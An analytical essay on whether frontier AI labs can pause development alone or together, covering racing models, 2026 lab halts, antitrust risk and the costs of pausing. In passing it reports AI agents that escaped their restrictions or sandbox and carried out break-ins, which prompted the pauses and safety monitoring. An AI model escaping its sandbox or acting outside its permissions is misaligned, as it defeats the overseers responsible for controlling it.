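Here Δ is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, s is how safe the leader's AI is, from 0 to 1, and e is how much the runner-up minds losing relative to disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), so it will cut its precautions whenever s is above Δ/e. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.4, the leader's AI can be at most 50% safe before the runner-up does this. If e is 1, the runner-up minds losing as much as disaster, and the limit falls to 20%.

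In this model, a lab's lead limits how cautious it can be, and pausing alone reduces that lead. Amodei made a similar argument about countries in September, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) identified five conditions that help labs cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit if they do, a small loss for a lab that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. A lone pause mainly affects trust. Evidence of a shared danger raises the shared loss that labs expect, and keeping the pause short limits what the lab loses if nobody follows.

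More recent game-theoretic models let labs respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI models get ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, both keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, much as in an assurance game.

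For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. If both firms slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year. Both would therefore be better off slowing down if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year.

In this model, even when the firms restrain themselves, the one that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually stops and waits. So a trailing lab that keeps launching products during a leader's pause may not have rejected cooperation, and it might slow down once it catches up.

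Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to one another. Labs make decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result seems more relevant to them, though publishing a lab's progress could still encourage a close rival to hurry.

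Labs can still have reasons to race after seeing evidence of a shared danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacles to slowing down into impatience for profits, the risk that each lab imposes on others, and the contest between them. A lab that becomes more worried about its own survival may still ignore the harm it could do to others and want to beat its rivals.

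### What the labs said and did in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way for leading labs to slow down or pause together. In July, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the letter asking for government help with pacing AI development and acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the letter had more than 1,200 signatures from AI company employees and that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

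In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Days later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its work too.

The dates suggest that OpenAI's example did not change Anthropic's mind. Anthropic's pause followed the incidents it disclosed in July and lasted several weeks, according to Mills and Sabin, so it probably began before OpenAI announced anything. Each lab was responding to its own agents' misbehaviour, though OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to talk about its pause.

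Anthropic was therefore probably keeping some RL environments shut while it argued that it had no need to pause. This was not strictly a contradiction, because the argument was about whether growing capabilities required a pause, not about repairs after an incident. But a rival that relied on the statement would have thought Anthropic was racing harder than it was, and in an assurance game a mistake like that keeps both labs racing.

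On 12 September the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Musk's support was the most surprising, since his company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had not joined earlier appeals for a slowdown.

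These endorsements were less spontaneous than they looked. Siddiqui had reported the day before that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

They also committed the labs to very little. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but it left limits on the speed of development to a later step that required coordination across the industry. OpenAI did halt training on 25 September, but only after one of its agents had escaped its restrictions.

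On 30 November Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and OpenAI proposed limits for all labs. OpenAI suggested requiring labs to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. Constantin pointed out that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

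OpenAI's proposal does not look like a response to Anthropic's delay, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the central idea the week before. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay.

### How to measure a shared limit

Pachocki suggested measuring a model's progress partly by its perplexity after pretraining, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Each lab could commit not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

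According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, while acknowledging that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded by publishing the equivalent results for Anthropic's models and offering to work on shared measures.

But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doubted that perplexity would work well as a limit. It doesn't capture what a model learns during RL, including much of its skill at writing code and solving scientific problems. Labs could also game it fairly easily. A limit on perplexity might mainly push them to do more RL, which would change how models improved without necessarily slowing them down. That would be a problem because the incidents that led to the summer's pauses involved agents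 acting on their own, which models learn to do during RL.

The exchange is probably the clearest case of reciprocity between labs in 2026. OpenAI disclosed information useful to its rivals, and Anthropic did the same within two weeks. But publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, so the exchange is weak evidence that labs would match each other's pauses.

### Launches while a rival was halted

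Launch dates are a rough check on what the labs said about slowing down. The table lists some launches during a rival's halt, along with Anthropic's launch shortly after its own call for a coordinated pause.

| Launch | Date | What had stopped, or who had called for a pause | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 4 12B | 3 June | Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview | A small model, not a close substitute |
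| Meta, Business Agent | Same week | Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview | A business product, not a new frontier model |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause five days earlier | Anthropic had not promised to stop alone |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | By 11 September | Some of Anthropic's RL environments were still shut on 1 September | OpenAI was already testing Astra by 7 August |
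| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | By November | Anthropic had put off pretraining from November to January | Amodei announced the delay only on 30 November |

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites the June launches as a sign that leading companies would not slow down voluntarily. The launches show that development continued, but not that anyone took advantage of a rival's halt, because companies plan launches long in advance. Google was almost certainly preparing Gemma 4 12B well before June.

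Rivals sometimes had little chance to exploit a pause. OpenAI's two-week stop in RL was over before the public heard about it, and so was most of Anthropic's summer pause. Unless the news leaked, rivals could not have changed their plans before then to take advantage. A lab that conceals a pause protects its position but gives up the chance to persuade others to join.

Launches are also so frequent that some will coincide with a halt by chance. Suppose six labs each launch a notable model every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one launch is about 45% during a six-day halt and over 98% during a six-week halt. Better evidence of exploitation would be that a rival, after hearing of the halt, brought forward a launch, moved computing power to a competing model or offered discounts to the halted lab's customers.

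OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the main halts. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI made none of these, although their leaders were among the four who endorsed pacing in September. No Meta leader was among the four, though some Meta employees had signed the July letter.

Chinese labs need a different test because Berkowitz found no similar movement towards slowing down in China. A Chinese lab that launched a model during an American halt would not be breaking its word, but the launch would help show how much ground the American lab was losing.

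### Can one lab's pause move the others?

The main argument against a lone pause is that it changes which lab is ahead but not what gets built. Anthropic made this argument in its June report, *When AI Builds Itself*. A lab that stopped while competitors continued would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider aim, so a lone pause would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Anthropic wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way to verify that they had.

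Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The release was consistent with its argument but did little to persuade critics. According to Fudan University, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its competitors to develop its own models. In September David Sacks, a former White House official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove they were seeking regulation that favoured them.

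Anthropic's November delay partly met that challenge. It is also hard to reconcile with the June report, unless the company thought six weeks was short enough to pause without its rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that is six months ahead and finds that it can pause for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. Six weeks would be about an eighth of that time. But the result follows largely from the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If labs are only two or three months apart, as Amodei suggests they often are, the leader has much less time to pause.

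Supporters of lone pauses reply that even a short one may show rivals that a danger is serious enough for a well-informed competitor to give something up. Anthropic's Amodei did give two reasons for wanting a slower pace, the Hugging Face break-in and faster progress in AI, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to them. In terms of the payoff tables, he had concluded that the danger was shared. But he cited the incident itself, not OpenAI's decision to pause. OpenAI might have had much the same effect by publishing a full account of the incident without stopping anything.

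A pause can also set an example. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". The practice of admitting outside evaluators may be spreading this way, since after Anthropic promised to admit them, a government statement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. But admitting evaluators slows a lab much less than pausing does, so it is easier for rivals to copy.

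Mowshowitz objects that leading by example requires Anthropic to build powerful models quickly, because a company has more influence when it is near the front. That encourages other companies to build faster too. If the safety practices they copy are inadequate, the result is a faster race with only modest precautions. This objection applies more to Anthropic's overall strategy than to any one pause, which doesn't speed up the race unless a rival uses it to overtake.

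Finally, a pause might encourage rivals to pause too. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer of an international agreement is serious. Work would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. But this argument concerns national policy, and a Chinese official would learn little about American policy from a six-week pause at one company. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain the technology is. A pause by one lab could narrow the gap but would do little to change the other three factors.

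Reciprocity between companies is more plausible, because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. A lab could make its next pause longer if others had matched its last one. But none of the 2026 halts clearly caused a rival to stop. The labs that stopped were mostly reacting to their own incidents, and Amodei presented the November delay as Anthropic's own initiative.

### When is it illegal to slow down together?

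Competitors could escape a prisoner's dilemma by making an agreement, but American antitrust law restricts such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agreed to raise prices would be breaking it, and companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly could be too.

On 18 September, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down improving their competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and three times their damages, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

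The complaint says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it contains no leaked emails or anonymous witnesses. Amodei wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the day after that Lehane confirmed that talks were under way. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal, and Altman's remark as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

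The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to a lab slowing down on its own. A company can defend itself by showing that it decided independently. All seven of the main halts were unilateral, so they are much safer legally than a joint pause would be.

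Pausing alone carries the least legal risk, but in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals have the least reason to match a lone pause. In an assurance game, labs need to know that others will stop too, but a private promise to stop if a rival does could look like an illegal agreement. Even a public offer to do so carries some risk, because the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements.

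AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call it a ruse. A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies, particularly if it froze their advantage over newer rivals or let them spend less on research while charging the same prices.

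Some kinds of cooperation may not need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety work from a restraint on competition. Sharing how an agent escaped its sandbox would be much easier to defend than agreeing not to launch a better model before a set date. OpenAI's proposed limits fall between the two. Each lab could adopt them separately, but they would slow the industry only if most labs did so, and a court might ask whether the labs had decided independently.

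## What does a pause cost the lab that makes it?

A lab that pauses alone avoids the legal risk of a joint slowdown, but it also bears the whole cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their caution was expensive, without putting a price on it. Outsiders can make a rough estimate by adding up the parts:

Net cost = delayed sales + lost customers + wasted computing power + costlier fundraising − avoided accidents − easier recruitment − customers' trust − cheaper training later

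The cost estimate has no separate term for lost research progress, because lost progress hurts a company mainly by delaying sales and driving customers to rivals, which the estimate already counts. It also has no term for researchers who move to safety work, since the lab pays their salaries either way.

### Figures and assertions

The labs have disclosed a few figures, but none of them is a total cost.

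| Lab and date | What it disclosed | Type | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | Assertion | Any amount of money or time |
| OpenAI, August | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers | Figure | How much work it covers |
| OpenAI, November | The September pause came "at a real competitive cost" | Assertion | Any lost sales or customers |
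| Anthropic, November | Pretraining will start at least six weeks late | Figure | The effect on the release date |
| Anthropic, November | More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work | Figure | The size of the teams they left |
| Anthropic, November | It gave up revenue or part of its lead "at many points" | Assertion | Amounts |

OpenAI used the phrase "great cost" to describe the work of meeting its new security standards, not just the pause. That work included rebuilding the systems in which its models run code. The only dollar estimate from the summer is for a separate expense, the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power for that investigation.

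### Computing power and staff

A lab that stops a training run still has to pay for its computers, but it can often use them for something else. Suppose the computers for a run cost $1 billion a month. Leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $460 million, but using them for work worth 80% as much as the training would reduce the loss to about $90 million. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that serving customers may have been worth nearly as much as training.

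Monitoring could use more computing power than the pause wastes because it continues after training resumes. Two weeks of complete idleness would waste 3.8% of a year's computing power. Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers would use more than that over a year if it covered more than about a fifth of the lab's computing. OpenAI has not disclosed that share. It told reporters it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web.

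Anthropic's staff reassignments may also outlast its delay. Nolan reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely to safety and security work before the company began moving 100 more. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the second group includes several of the most senior leaders of its work on more capable models. Losing them could slow research more than losing the same number of other staff.

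Not all of these moves resulted from the pause. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic began moving its 150 product engineers to security work in April. That was three months before it disclosed the incidents that led to its summer pause. The security work also benefited the company, which Amodei said had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

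### How much progress is lost in six weeks?

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. If that trend continued, the growth over a pause of t months would be:

Growth = 2^(t/3.6)

Without a pause, a lab whose best model could handle 20-hour tasks would expect to reach 26-hour tasks in six weeks, an increase of 30%. OpenAI's September pause may have lasted 11 days, in which the expected increase is 7%, or about an hour and a half on a 20-hour task.

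These factors are probably too high as estimates of what the labs lost. The trend reflects every source of progress, including RL and better research methods, and a pause stops only some of them. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing.

A later start also doesn't have to delay the release by the same amount. Suppose pretraining takes 90 days and methods developed during the pause shorten it by 10%, or nine days. If the lab also uses the pause to finish three weeks of security work it would otherwise have done before release, the model will reach customers only 12 days late. The lost growth then falls from a factor of 1.3 to 1.08. Lifland's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days implies a factor of less than 1.02.

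A lab that uses each model to help build the next could lose more than the trend suggests, because a late model also delays its successor. According to Constantin, Anthropic said a few weeks before the delay that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Its rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research could therefore slow its progress considerably. If Anthropic trained four of these models a year, the waits would add up to 56 days, longer than the six-week delay. But its researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so they would lose only the new model's improvement over it.

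### How much could a lab lose in sales?

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has annual sales of $50 billion and expects its next model to add $10 billion a year in sales. The table shows the estimated cost to the lab of a six-week pause under low and high assumptions.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the release | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Delayed sales of the new model | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
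| Existing sales that move to rivals | 1% for three months | 10% for a year |
| Sales lost to rivals | $0.1 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Total | $0.5 billion | $6.2 billion |

The high estimate is 12 times the low one, mostly because of the assumptions about switching. Both are estimates of lost sales, and the lost profit would be smaller because serving fewer customers takes less computing power.

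Actual growth rates suggest that the estimates of delayed sales are reasonable. Ramp, which manages corporate cards and bills, tracks what American businesses spend on AI. In October, their spending on tokens (the small pieces of text by which labs charge for heavy use) grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. If a pause stopped growth for six weeks and the lab never made up the lost growth, a lab with $50 billion in sales would lose about $1.4 billion over the next year at OpenAI's rate, or $0.3 billion at Anthropic's.

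Anthropic may lose revenue sooner from another of its decisions. Constantin reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and that this has delayed some launches. Those models were much closer to earning money than one whose pretraining hasn't begun.

### Did customers leave?

Neither lab had published accounts by August, so analysts had to rely on outside spending data, as Kitson (2026) noted in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. The table shows the share of Ramp's business customers that paid each lab. The May and July figures come from a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), and the rest come from Kharazian.

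| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Halts around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39% | 41% | Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview |
| July | Almost 40% | Almost 44% | OpenAI stopped some research after the Hugging Face break-in |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | Anthropic disclosed its summer pause; OpenAI stopped training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | OpenAI resumed training |

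Neither lab lost a noticeable share of these customers. OpenAI's share did not grow in October, while Anthropic's grew by 1.1 percentage points, which might be a small effect of the September halt. But spending on OpenAI's tokens grew faster than spending on Anthropic's that month, which is evidence against such an effect. The average token price also fell by 21%, so if OpenAI's prices fell by as much, its customers used about 29% more tokens than in September.

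Ramp's sample of more than 70,000 companies leans towards technology and excludes many large enterprises. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and the new model could have attracted enough customers to hide the loss of others. The Ramp figures do not yet cover the period after Anthropic's November announcement.

Customer counts can also hide large changes in revenue. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If a lab lost a tenth of those big spenders, its revenue would fall by about 8%, but its customer count would fall by only 0.1%.

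Many businesses can also shift their spending without leaving either lab. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, reported that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. That share must have reached at least 28.6% by October, because 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI that month, while the shares paying OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 85.4%. Kharazian thought these customers might be using different models for different teams, or trying out a second supplier before choosing one. A pause would cost a lab more in the second case, because the lab might lose the customer for good.

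How easily customers can switch depends on how they use the models. Programmers can change models quickly, and Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* called their switching costs "minimal". A business that has built its own agents with one lab's tools has more to redo. Marshall's (2026) *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* reports an August survey in which 52 of 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest that Anthropic's customers could leave more easily than OpenAI's.

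Customers did respond to new products. Сизов wrote that businesses were willing to switch back and forth between labs as each released new models. Kharazian attributed OpenAI's summer gains to the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol, and said Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and its rules on storing customers' data. OpenAI made those gains in the same quarter as its first pause. The low assumption about switching therefore looks more realistic for a short training pause, while the high one might apply if a pause left a lab without a competitive model.

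### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra gives a rough idea of what a withheld release costs. The company had planned to launch the model in October. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI therefore went without a new top model for 17 to 47 days longer than planned. If that model would have added $10 billion a year in sales, the delay cost OpenAI $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion in sales.

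The true figure could easily be lower. OpenAI still had a strong product to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It also seems to have gone ahead with the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, since it compared that model's prices with GPT-6.2 Sol's.

OpenAI also cut token prices by 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and said the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If customers saved as much on their own tasks, they would have to give the model more than three times as much work for OpenAI to earn the same revenue. When the main improvement is a lower price, a few weeks' delay may cost customers more than it costs the lab.

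OpenAI also lost what it spent training GPT-6.1 Astra, except for any work it could reuse. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that work went into GPT-6.2 Astra. If most of it did, the cancellation was closer to a few weeks' delay than to the loss of a model.

The summer slowdown is harder to measure. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released it 27 days later. Outsiders cannot tell how late the model was because OpenAI had not published a launch date.

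### Raising money

Frontier labs spend heavily before they earn a profit, so a pause that worries investors could make expansion more expensive. OpenAI expects no profit before 2030 but has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web. If a lab has to sell $20 billion of new shares for 5% less than they are worth, its existing shareholders lose about $1 billion.

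Anthropic avoided most of this risk in November because it had already raised $81 billion. It will probably need more money eventually, but by then investors will know how the delay turned out. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that some of the company's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another found the warnings credible. So caution may make some investors more willing to invest and others less, and the rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November doesn't show which effect is larger.

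### What a lab gets back

The largest possible saving from a pause comes from preventing an accident. Suppose an accident would cost the lab $50 billion and half of its lost sales would have been profit. Under the low sales estimate, a pause would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of an accident by about 0.5 percentage points. Under the high estimate, the reduction would have to be about six percentage points. The smaller reduction seems achievable for a lab that has just found a serious hole in its security, but the larger one is a lot to expect from six weeks' work unless the risk was already very high.

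Recruitment is another benefit, and Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. But researchers who want above all to build the most capable models might leave during a long pause for a lab that is still training. Amodei writes that responsible practices "sometimes" attract customers too. The Ramp data are equally consistent with customers trusting a lab more after a halt and with most of them not noticing it.

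Waiting can also make training cheaper. If better methods and equipment cut the cost of a $2 billion run by 10% in six weeks, the lab saves $200 million. However, training gets cheaper for its rivals too, and because token prices are falling, a late model may earn less for the same work. The saving is largest for a lab that can wait without losing customers.

### Longer pauses and closer rivals

The cost of a pause rises faster once the pause outlasts the lab's lead, which is the time between its planned launch and the launch of a rival's equally good model. In this example, the same lab has $50 billion in sales, and a pause delays its release by the full length of the pause. For each week that a rival has a better model, 1% of the lab's existing sales move to that rival for a year.

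| Length of pause | Lost sales with a 2-week lead | Lost sales with a 12-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 6 weeks | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 12 weeks | $7.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 26 weeks | $17.0 billion | $12.0 billion |

A six-week pause costs eight times as much as a two-week pause if the lab has a two-week lead, but only three times as much, in proportion to its length, if the lead is 12 weeks. In practice, the losses might grow more slowly after a while because the customers who can switch most easily will leave first. Losses might also jump when large contracts come up for renewal.

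Leads at the frontier can be very short. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Fable's score excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. One test chosen by a competitor doesn't establish which model is better overall, but customers comparing prices would notice the difference.

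Anthropic has other close rivals. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. SpaceXAI is smaller, but the share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%. Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on both leading labs' prices. Each week that Anthropic extends its delay beyond January could therefore cost it more than each of the first six did.
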